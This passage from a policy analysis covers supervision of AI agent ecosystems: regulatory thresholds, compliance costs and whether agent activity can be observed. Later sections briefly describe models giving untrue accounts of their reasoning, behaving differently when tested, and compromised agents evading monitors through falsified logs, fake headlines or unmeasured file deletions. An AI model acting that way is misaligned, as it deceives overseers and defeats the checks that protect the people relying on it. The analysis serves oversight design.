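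Faking a high count is also cheap. Ling and colleagues calculate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. If a law had given a supervisor new powers at 100 million agent payments, a few operators paying themselves would have triggered it. A better threshold would measure dependence, such as the number of hospitals that could not order supplies if a given model failed.

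Speed is a further problem. Silicon Valley Bank crossed a $100 billion size threshold in 2021, but because of averaging and transition periods, it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. It failed in 2023. To avoid this, legislators would have to set the trigger well below the level that worries them. If agents' share of orders grows g-fold a year and the supervisor needs L years to prepare, then:

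trigger = dangerous share / g^L

Suppose a 10% share would be dangerous and agents' share is growing tenfold a year. A supervisor that needs one year to prepare should start when the share reaches 1%. One that needs two years should start at 0.1%, which is only twice the share that Stripe's figures imply for late 2026. At that growth rate, agents would reach 0.1% less than four months later. Nobody knows what share would be dangerous, and growth may slow sharply. But a supervisor that hires no one until agents become important could be years late.

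### Signs that the time has come

Different powers need different evidence, so a single date for "regulating agents" makes little sense. These observations would each justify a further step:

| Observation | Position in late 2026 | Step it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Agents handle more of a vital service than staff could take over by hand | Far off in online shopping, unknown for hospital supplies | Compulsory spare capacity |
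| An update to one model visibly changes orders at many firms | Nobody collects the data | Limits on dependence on one model |
| Agents trade with many unrelated agents, and sellers share customers | Most x402 payments stay within linked groups of wallets | Rules for trade between agents, including circuit breakers |
| A proposed measure keeps its meaning for a year or more | The protocols' share of agent orders fell from 85% to 20% in eleven weeks | Fixed numerical thresholds |

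A serious near miss, in which a fault in a shared model disrupted several firms at once, would also be a reason to move faster.

A supervisor could not observe most of these signs without data from firms. Forter and Stripe choose when to publish figures about their own customers, and neither has any duty to continue. Blockchain payments are public, but they cover only a tiny part of what agents do. A basic reporting duty therefore has to come before the other rules, because officials would need the data to judge when to introduce them.

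## Who would bear the cost of compliance?

Even a simple reporting duty costs money. Every firm needs someone to read the law, set up the records and answer the regulator's questions, and much of this work is the same however many customers the firm has.

Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. A firm with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, which would probably wipe out its profit, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.02%. The large firm may even benefit if the rule drives small rivals out of business, which gives it a reason to lobby for such rules.

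Most duties also have a part that grows with the firm, since a company with more agents has more to report. If a firm with revenue R pays a fixed amount F plus a share v of its revenue, then:

compliance cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v

As the firm grows, F/R shrinks toward zero, while v stays the same. A rule therefore favors large firms only to the extent that its cost is fixed.

### What an exemption changes

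Lawmakers often protect small firms by exempting them. Suppose the $2 million duty applies only to firms with revenue of $500 million or more, and that firms keep 10% of revenue as profit before compliance. A firm just below the threshold makes about $50 million. If its revenue grows to $510 million, it makes $51 million before compliance and $49 million after. Its revenue has to reach $520 million for it to make $50 million again, so a firm that doesn't expect to grow that much may choose to stay below the threshold.

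If the line were at $10 million instead, a firm just below it would make a profit of about $1 million and would have to triple its revenue to $30 million before crossing the line paid off. In both cases the firm needs another $20 million of revenue, which is the compliance cost divided by the profit margin. That is 4% growth for the larger firm but 200% for the smaller one, so a high line does much less damage.

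France offers good evidence because many of its labor laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labor. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. According to the Cato Institute's summary of their work, only minor innovations declined. Firms willing to cross the threshold apparently aimed for inventions big enough to take them well past it.

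Comparing firms just below and just above a size threshold isolates a rule's effect fairly well, because a firm with 48 employees is otherwise much like one with 52. Economy-wide estimates, such as the 5.4% loss of innovation in a 2021 draft of *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, depend more on the researchers' model.

American companies behave similarly. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found that listed firms cluster just below the thresholds for disclosure and governance rules. It estimated the total cost of these rules at 4.1% of the median firm's market value, but concluded that rising costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

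### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, restricts what firms may do with the personal data of people in the European Union. It applies to firms worldwide, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's global revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, video and visitor statistics. They had software visit more than 27,000 sites throughout 2018 while appearing to browse from France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

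Three-quarters of the drop in vendors happened within two days of the deadline, which makes the law by far the most likely cause. The longer-term effect is much less certain. Both measures returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although advertising vendors remained 6.3% more concentrated. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law.

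The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused it. A hospital worried about liability might likewise choose the best-known AI provider, even if the law treated all providers equally.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives a more alarming estimate, based on 4.1 million apps tracked in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The researchers concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. Apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations became scarcer almost as fast as apps in general, so the losses were not limited to unpopular apps. They estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

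Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of the apps. In December 2017, Google had announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on March 29, 2018, eight weeks before the law took effect. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store had no comparable drop in 2018.

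This seriously weakens the claim about disappearing apps. The finding about new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But the decline began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing, and there were few unaffected apps for comparison. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. One respondent wrote, "Removed several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk". The law probably deterred some new apps, though perhaps far fewer than half.

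### Small banks after 2010

Congress rewrote American bank regulation in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and small banks have complained about the cost ever since. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) used survey answers from 469 banks to compare their compliance costs. Banks with less than $100 million of assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance in 2014, or 8.7% of their expenses other than interest. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion of assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9%.

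These figures imply that the larger banks had about 33 times the expenses of the smallest ones but only 11 times the compliance costs. If we use expenses instead of revenue in the formula, a fixed cost of about $113,000 plus 2.7% of expenses would match both groups' compliance costs. The fixed part would then make up about 69% of the smallest banks' compliance costs and only 6% of the larger banks'. These estimates are rough because they treat the averages as if they described two typical banks.

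The St. Louis Fed checked supervisors' confidential ratings of bank management and found no sign that the larger banks' relatively lower spending reflected poorer compliance.

Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, used ten years of the same kind of survey. Depending on the year, the smallest quarter of community banks attributed 11% to 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, while the largest quarter attributed 5.6% to 9.6%. The gap was wider for consultants' fees, but for legal costs it was clear in only one year. About a tenth of banks answered, and bankers who want lighter rules have a reason to give high figures. The survey can't show how much of the burden came from the 2010 law.

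*Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* (Hogan, 2019) compared American banks before and after the law and estimated that their expenses other than interest rose by $64.5 billion a year, with larger percentage increases at banks with under $10 billion of assets. But much else changed after the crisis, so the law may not account for all of the increase. Large banks' legal fees rose by $12.4 billion a year, for example, and some of that was probably the cost of lawsuits over old mortgages.

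Cyree's *The Effects of Regulatory Compliance for Small Banks Around Crisis-Based Regulation* reports that five of six indicators for small banks moved in the direction expected under a heavier burden. Scott Burns, Hogan's co-author, acknowledges in an article for AIER, an economic research institute, that two official studies found little effect on bank costs. The Philadelphia Fed found that new mortgage rules probably affected small banks significantly despite a wide range of exemptions.

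*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates the cost of regulation from how far banks went to avoid it, rather than from surveys. After a 2010 law set stricter requirements at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets, an unusual number of banks stayed just below those thresholds. There was no such cluster before the law, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rules began. The growth that banks gave up implied that crossing the $10 billion threshold was equivalent to a 0.41% tax on profits, and that crossing the $50 billion threshold added another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, this came to about $4.2 million a year, much less than banks' own estimates.

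This is the most convincing of the banking studies, though estimating a dollar cost from the clusters requires a model of how banks choose their size. It also measures only the cost of duties that begin at the two size thresholds, so it does not refute the complaints of a bank with $100 million of assets.

### Why mid-sized firms may pay most

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) is the broadest study, covering the whole American economy. The researchers combined government wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces with descriptions of 19,636 job tasks. They judged how far each task involved following rules, then estimated the share of each firm's wages that paid for compliance. On their narrowest definition, the average was 1.34%.

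The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to exemptions for small firms, and the decline among larger firms to fixed costs, which the largest firms spread over more workers by hiring specialists. They found no evidence that uneven enforcement explained the pattern.

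The pattern held among firms in the same industry and state, and within individual firms as their size changed. That rules out many alternative explanations, but the study measures the combined burden of all regulation and cannot show what any one rule did. It also leaves out the costs of outside lawyers and of first setting up a compliance system, as well as firms that never opened because of the rules. The burden on small firms may therefore be larger than the figures show.

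For AI, the result suggests that the most vulnerable company may be one that has just outgrown its exemption. This might be a developer with a few hundred employees that competes with the market leaders but is too small to have a compliance department.

### Rules aimed at the largest firms

Supporters of a macroprudential supervisor can reply that its rules would burden large firms more than small ones. International standards require the banks that matter most to the global system to hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 2% surcharge must hold an extra $20 billion, while a local bank has no surcharge. The minimum level of protection that Nagaraj and Lee favor for AI agents would likewise rise with a firm's reach.

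This is a good answer to the fixed-cost objection, but it does not guarantee a less concentrated market. When Alvero and colleagues simulated banking with and without the 2010 rules, the biggest banks gained market share under the rules, even though they faced the strictest ones. Medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the thresholds, and fewer small banks opened because a bank's prospects were worse at every size. The simulation omits any effect of the rules on how much risk the big banks take.

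Designating a firm as systemically important is meant to restrain it, but may also help it by suggesting that the government would never let it fail. In 1984, an American bank regulator told Congress that the eleven largest banks were too big to fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990) that those banks' shares rose by about 1.3% more than market movements would explain. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge less interest, and the favored firm can outgrow its rivals.

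But companies don't usually treat designation as a benefit. MetLife went to court to escape it, and its shares rose about 5% on the day it won. Investors evidently thought the burden outweighed any promise of rescue. The 1984 statement also imposed no new duties, so it is a better measure of a rescue promise than of designation as the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) practiced it.

Designating an AI provider might matter more to its customers than to its lenders. A hospital could choose a designated provider because it expects the government to keep that provider's model running in an emergency. Every hospital that reasoned this way would increase the dependence that led to the designation. A supervisor could weaken this effect by planning to move customers to another provider and saying clearly that it would not rescue the owners.

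### When a duty travels by contract

Large firms can pass duties on to small ones that the law exempts. The 2010 bank law also required listed companies to find out whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around Congo. Those companies sent questionnaires down their supply chains, and many private firms that the law did not cover had to answer them.

A designated AI provider would have similar reasons to involve its customers in compliance. Suppose it required each customer to keep detailed logs and complete a yearly review, at a cost of $20,000. A hospital group with $1 billion of revenue would pay 0.002% of it, but a clinic with $1 million would pay 2%. A supervisor could reduce the clinic's cost by writing one standard form that all providers had to accept.

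Thomas expects companies that sell computing power to pass his proposed levy on to all their customers. Each customer would pay in proportion to the computing power it used, so the levy would burden small firms much less than a fixed duty would.

### Whom the state AI laws cover

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and all of them put the heaviest duties on large companies:

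| Law | Companies with the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
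| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

California defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties, including incident reports. A startup that adapts somebody else's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses that much computing power itself.

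At these thresholds, the fixed-cost problem looks small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $2 million compliance program would cost 0.4% of revenue. Even ten engineers at $1 million a year each, the benchmark Thomas uses, would cost 2%. He also points out that taking part in a self-regulatory body costs a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs concern a wider law, the EU's AI Act, and predate any experience with it. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, calculated that year that a business with €10 million of revenue could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. That would be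 4% of its revenue, a heavy burden. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the fixed cost of setting up a quality management system, which some firms already have and others would have to build from scratch.

An ecosystem-level supervisor would need to know who runs agents on which models, and the state laws don't collect that data. If every user had to report it, thousands of small organizations would bear the burden. Getting the data from the main providers would be far cheaper, because they already know who their business customers are.

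### Open-weight models

That shortcut fails for open-weight models, because their developers may not know who uses them and so have no customer list to hand over. Somebody else has to do the reporting and testing, probably the user.

Suppose 5,000 firms rely on a closed model, and its provider spends $2 million a year on testing and reports, or $400 per firm. If another 5,000 firms use an open model and each has to spend $50,000 to test it, together they would spend $250 million, largely repeating one another's work. Many would switch to the closed model, even if the open one were just as safe.

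Thomas would make the companies that deploy foreign open-weight models bear the cost of compliance, but he suggests a sensible way to reduce it. The supervising agency could test popular open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company could then use any model on the register after attesting under penalty that it had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous through further training.

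A small company might struggle to make that promise honestly. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that further training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. So the register would need to come with a cheap standard test that companies could run on their adapted versions.

Revenue thresholds also work badly for open models. A laboratory that gives its model away may earn very little, even if thousands of firms depend on the model. A threshold based on dependence would cover the laboratory, but it might have no income to pay for its new duties. Public funding would make more sense than a fee, since the whole economy would benefit from the tests.

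### What small developers and open-source advocates say

Many of AI startups' objections date from the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In a letter organized by the startup investor Y Combinator, more than 100 AI startups complained that its standards were vague and that it would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. Few signatories could have afforded to train such a model, but many built products on models that larger companies had released.

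The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded an AI startup, made a related argument in Fortune in August 2024. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, and she warned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might disappear. Legislators had already limited this duty to copies that the developer controlled, which answered much of her concern but left nobody responsible for shutting down the other copies.

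Open-source groups have mostly asked for rules that fit the way they work. In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others asked the EU to clarify that sharing a component in a public repository would not by itself bring a programmer under the Act, and to set requirements in proportion to a developer's role and means. The final Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A 2023 joint statement published by Mozilla warned that hasty regulation could "lead to concentrations of power in ways that hurt competition and innovation".

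Some supporters of regulation agree. Joseph Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, would exempt ordinary deployers, startups that use someone else's model, and researchers who experiment with open systems. He also worries that an AI self-regulator could become "a cartel for the largest labs".

### When a safety rule increases common exposure

For a macroprudential supervisor, losing small suppliers would be a safety problem as well as an economic one. With fewer models on the market, more agents would share each one, so a rule meant to reduce common exposure could increase it. If compliance costs reduced the market from five equally popular models to three, and the models' faults were unrelated, the earlier formula for a fleet's losses implies that the variance of the average loss would rise by about two-thirds.

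Losing an open model might be especially harmful. A hospital with a copy on its own computers can keep using it when a cloud provider fails or a company withdraws its product. But ten open models descended from the same original may share its faults, so counting the products on the market can overstate the real variety.

A supervisor could check for this damage. Before introducing a rule, it could record how many independent models serve each vital sector and what share of users depends on the largest. If small suppliers began to leave after the rule took effect, the supervisor could raise the threshold or pay for more of the testing.

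## Are agent ecosystems easier to observe than banks?

Counting the independent models in a sector takes data that no supervisor has yet. Supporters of an ecosystem-level supervisor think such data would be easier to get for AI agents than for banks, and this is their main reply to the objections from finance. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. Nobody could look up who stood to lose what, and lawyers and trading partners spent years working it out. An AI agent acts through software, which can record every request the agent sends and every answer it receives.

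*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents' actions are arguably easier to follow than people's, because developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically. It adds that agents also work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, and that the models inside them are opaque.

A supervisor with good records could in principle trace an agent's action to the company behind it, rerun the agent from the same starting point, test a copy in a simulated crisis, and halt the original. A bank examiner cannot run repeated trials of how a bank's treasurer would react to a jump in interest rates. If all this worked, the supervisor could watch trouble develop and would depend less on forecasts. But someone would have to record the right information, understand it, and act in time.

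### Identifiers, logs and separate channels

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three measures. An identifier attached to an agent's requests lets the other party know that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks bad behavior. Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later investigation. The company that runs the agent as a service would do most of this work, because it already handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

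An identifier could also link to a card listing the agent's underlying model, its tools and the people responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would add the agent that started it and any agents it started. The model's name would be the most useful entry for an ecosystem-level supervisor. A supplier that received 500 orders for gloves in an hour could check whether they all came from agents running on the same model.

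Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the tokens agents now use to log in to a service cannot link their activity there to what they do elsewhere. They propose identifiers that work across services, and "agent channels" that separate agents' traffic from people's. In an emergency, a booking site could close its agent channel and keep serving human customers.

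Finance had a similar problem. After 2008, governments found that firms had no common identifier, so they backed a 20-character code for every company that trades. The European Union spread its use by barring investment firms from trading for corporate clients without one. Websites could likewise turn away agents without an ID, as long as they could tell agents from people.

That may be getting harder, because many shopping agents already bypass the protocols built for them. Closing an agent channel would not stop those agents. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might soon be able to use sites built for people, and that there might be little time to encourage separate channels.

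*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace agents that nobody has registered. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the AI vendor searches its records for that text. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly on real agents when nobody was trying to hide, and a subtler kind survived rewording. The method helps only once someone is suspicious and a vendor has the records.

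In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) sketch an oversight system for a whole market. Automated overseers would watch transactions and flag anything odd. A second automated layer could freeze an account or payment while it gathered evidence, and people would decide only the hardest cases. The system would need a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions. They want small pilots first, such as running a university campus's energy grid. They concede that there may be no single party able to see the state of the whole market, because so many people and organizations control the agents.

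*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes filling that gap in finance with software agents run by regulators, which would look for destabilizing patterns in anonymized measurements from many firms. This is technically the closest design to an ecosystem-level supervisor, though it covers one sector.

Much of this is still on paper:

| Means of observation | Position in late 2026 |
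|---|---|
| Activity logs kept by AI providers and business users | In use, without a common format |
| Protocols built for agents | In use, but many shopping agents bypass them |
| Public registers of agents | Available for some payments, voluntary, and mostly ignored |
| Identifiers that follow an agent across services | Proposed |
| Regulators' software that reads data on many firms' agents | Proposed |
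| Automatic halts | In use on stock exchanges, proposed for agents in general |

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027 or later.

### Markets built for observation

Researchers who build their own market of agents can record almost everything in it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), four AI sellers competed for four AI buyers, and the researchers put all the prompts and answers online.

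Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft. Customers' agents look for, say, a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and free parking, and businesses' agents reply with offers. Every search, message, offer and payment goes through one central system. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool worked perfectly, but results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models favored the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one.

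A supervisor would want to know about this bias because it rewards businesses for responding quickly rather than for responding well. But a list of completed purchases would not reveal it. An investigator would also need the rejected offers and the order in which all the offers arrived, and in a real market several companies would hold those records.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the correlation r in the formula for a fleet's losses. The researchers gave seven models 64 trading situations, five times each. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike. Even a very large group of such models would have about half the variance of a single one.

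Whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference, though with only seven models in the comparison, a real difference could have gone unnoticed. If the result holds up, it is a problem for the plan to map common exposures by listing who uses whose model, because two hospitals could use rival developers' models and still make the same mistake on the same day.

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more AI traders took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In another version, every AI trader received the same eight comments each round, all claiming the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than its stated value. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The traders' similarity helped when their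 information was right and hurt when it was wrong, so a supervisor who measured only similarity could not have predicted its effect.

Wang and Saxena (2026) tested crashes more directly in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Three recent models each sold their whole holding after reading one fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, the headline caused a crash in every run. In a second test, without an attacker, a 9.2% fall, about the size of the 2010 flash crash, grew to 17.3% when the market included 400 agents that sold as prices dropped.

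The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. The real rule generally stops trading only after a price has stayed at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, so it suits a sustained fall better than a single burst of orders. An automatic freeze and strict loss limits, both outside the AI model, removed the extra damage in the two tests without any insight into the models' reasoning. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, since real firms would give their agents different instructions and holdings.

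### Finance's attempt to record everything

Electronic records don't always make a market failure quick to explain. Computers handled and recorded the trading in the 2010 flash crash, but the staff of two American regulators needed almost five months to publish a full explanation. Exchanges kept separate records, and those for shares did not identify the customer behind each order. The investigators concluded that one automated program selling $4.1 billion of futures had set off the fall when traders were already nervous.

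Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The official report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed.

Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a remedy, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which would track every order for American shares and options from start to finish and link it to a customer. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the industry's detailed plan in 2016. The first contractor lost the job in 2019, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash. The 2016 plan estimated that the central database would cost roughly $50 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget was about $250 million. Critics disliked having so many investors'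 details in one place, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years.

The audit trail was a fairly easy case because the SEC already knew the exchanges and brokers, and an order consists of a few standard facts such as price, quantity and time. An agent's log may contain emails, web pages, medical notes and computer code. A supervisor that tried to collect all this would probably repeat the audit trail's history at greater expense. Regularly listing which organizations depend on which models would be a far smaller job.

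Even a short list has to draw on several companies because, as Reed and colleagues describe, the knowledge is scattered. For a purchasing agent, the developer might know when the model changed, a software company might hold the agent's instructions, and only the hospital would know why it needed the gloves.

Privacy is a harder obstacle. Chan and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that if agents do much of what people now do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Some cloud companies promise business customers that they will not store inputs and outputs, and under one arrangement Google kept them for only 72 hours. Under such terms, most of the evidence would be gone before an investigation like the one into the flash crash could start.

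Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A hospital could prove that no single AI provider handled more than half of its orders without naming the providers. That would satisfy a microprudential examiner, but a macroprudential supervisor needs the names, or at least consistent codes for them, to count how many hospitals share a provider.

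Some agents have no outside provider, because firms can run open-weight models on their own computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could spot large deployments by the resources they use. This method would miss a thousand small firms each running a copy of the same model, although together they could be a serious common exposure.

Financial authorities have the legal right to inspect banks but still know little about the AI they use. The Financial Stability Board said in 2024 that it lacked data on how widely financial firms used AI, and a follow-up in 2025 found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it. Banks could answer many of the basic questions from their own contracts. Much of the data is missing because nobody has required banks to report it in a common format.

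### Knowing what happened without knowing why

The American broker Knight Capital had the information it needed to avert a disaster in August 2012. The SEC later found that, before the market opened, one of the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in its trading software. Nobody acted on them, because the system was not meant as an alarm. The software then sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

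A supervisor of agents would have far more messages to sort. Suppose a million agents each take 300 recorded steps a day and an automatic filter flags 1% of them, or three million steps. If a person needed five minutes to check each flagged step, the checking would take 250,000 hours a day, or about 31,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Most of it would have to be automated, and automated checks also make errors. When Wang and Saxena had an AI system rate the 15 trading designs alongside two human experts, its ratings differed from the experts' on 53% of the judgments.

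Asking the agent for its reasons may not help either. Reed and colleagues point out that a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

The logs can also fit several shared causes equally well. Suppose they show a thousand purchasing agents ordering extra gloves on the same morning. A model update may have made the agents more cautious, they may all have read the same false news story, or there may be a real shortage. The orders would look identical in all three cases, but the right response would be to reverse the update in the first, correct the story in the second, and leave the agents alone in the third.

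Agents have an advantage over banks here because an investigator could rerun copies of them, once with the old version of the model and once without the news story. If the extra orders disappeared only in the first test, the update would be the likely cause. Such tests can reveal a lot, as when Hansen and Lee swapped the colors on the clues in their trading experiment and found that models bought on bad news.

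To replay the morning accurately, though, the investigator would need the old model, each agent's instructions and memory, and everything the agents had read. The investigator would have to run the test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. A copy running alone would not face the rising prices that the other 999 agents helped cause, so the investigator would have to simulate the market too.

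A supervisor also can't assume that an agent matches its description. Seven of the designs that Wang and Saxena studied had public code, and in four of those the code lacked a component described in the paper or documentation. These were academic prototypes, and commercial products may be better documented. Even so, a register based on firms' own descriptions would need spot checks.

### Fifty seconds

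Suppose a fault starts in 10 agents and the number affected doubles every five seconds. After t seconds the number is:

10 × 2^(t/5)

| Seconds before a halt | Agents affected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 640 |
| 50 | 10,240 |
| 60 | 40,960 |

The doubling time is invented, and real growth would slow as fewer vulnerable agents remained. But at anything like this speed, an official who took a minute to read an alert and press a button would be too late for tens of thousands of agents. The human experts in Tomašev and colleagues' design could only help with the aftermath. Any halt would have to be automatic and follow rules written in advance.

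The flash crash is good evidence that such a halt can work. As prices fell, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause stopped the fall before anyone knew what had caused it.

A badly designed halt can also add to a panic. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, and officials suspended it after it closed the stock market early on two of its first four days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in. Agents that knew a supervisor's thresholds might do the same, and much faster.

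Stock exchanges close every night, so they can survive a pause of a few minutes, but hospitals and power grids run continuously. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that authorities could suspend AI in a financial crisis, because it may be unclear how the system would work with a key part turned off. If agents place a bank's hedges, which are trades that offset its risks, stopping the agents leaves the bank exposed. Many banks also seem unprepared to try. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either a way to shut down their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

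The usefulness of an off switch therefore depends on how much spare capacity there is to do the agents' work. A supervisor could ask a hospital to turn off its purchasing agents for a quiet afternoon and see whether the staff could take over. If they could not, the supervisor would know not to order a halt during a crisis, and the test would show the hospital what to fix.

Some faults also persist after a halt. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Everyone could see the failure, and the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that protected only the machines that had not yet installed it. Technicians had to repair many of the others by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still canceling flights days later.

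### What monitoring can catch

In the fourth chapter of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee work out when a monitor can keep an agent within its limits. They imagine that a fault or an attacker makes the agent's risk drift steadily toward a limit, while monitors take noisy readings at intervals. The average time to detect the drift is:

detection time = Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α)/D)

Here Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms, and D measures how much evidence each reading provides. In one of the paper's examples, monitors check a trading agent every tenth of a second, with α at 0.001 and D at 0.2. Detection takes about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds. The agent's drift would take 20 seconds to reach its limit, so there is plenty of time to intervene. If the monitors checked every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes, long after the agent had passed its limit.

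So monitoring can catch gradual, reversible problems if the readings are frequent enough. It misses problems that move too quickly, problems that end before enough evidence has built up, and problems that no monitor measures. Adding more monitors of the same kind would not help with the last group. For example, if every monitor counts how many files a coding agent deletes but none records which files, the agent could switch from deleting scratch copies to deleting vital files without any change in the readings.

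Extra monitors also add little if they share a source of error. Five monitors that read the same activity log will all miss an attack that falsifies it. Kurshan and colleagues raise a related danger in finance, where firms depend on a few vendors' models. An attack on those models could also affect the tools the regulator needs to respond.

One of Nagaraj and Lee's practical lessons is that monitors should record what an agent attempts as well as what it achieves. If a gateway blocks every oversized order, a compromised agent can keep submitting them without any appearing in the list of completed trades. A log of blocked orders would show the attempts.

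Their most pessimistic result concerns irreversible acts, such as sending money that nobody can recall. If such acts occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in a period of length T is:

1 − e^(−λT)

At a rate of 1% a month, the chance over a year is about 11%. The formula has no term for the number or quality of monitors, so more or better monitoring doesn't lower the chance in this model. Removing some of the agent's permissions does, and if that halved the rate, the chance would fall to about 6%.

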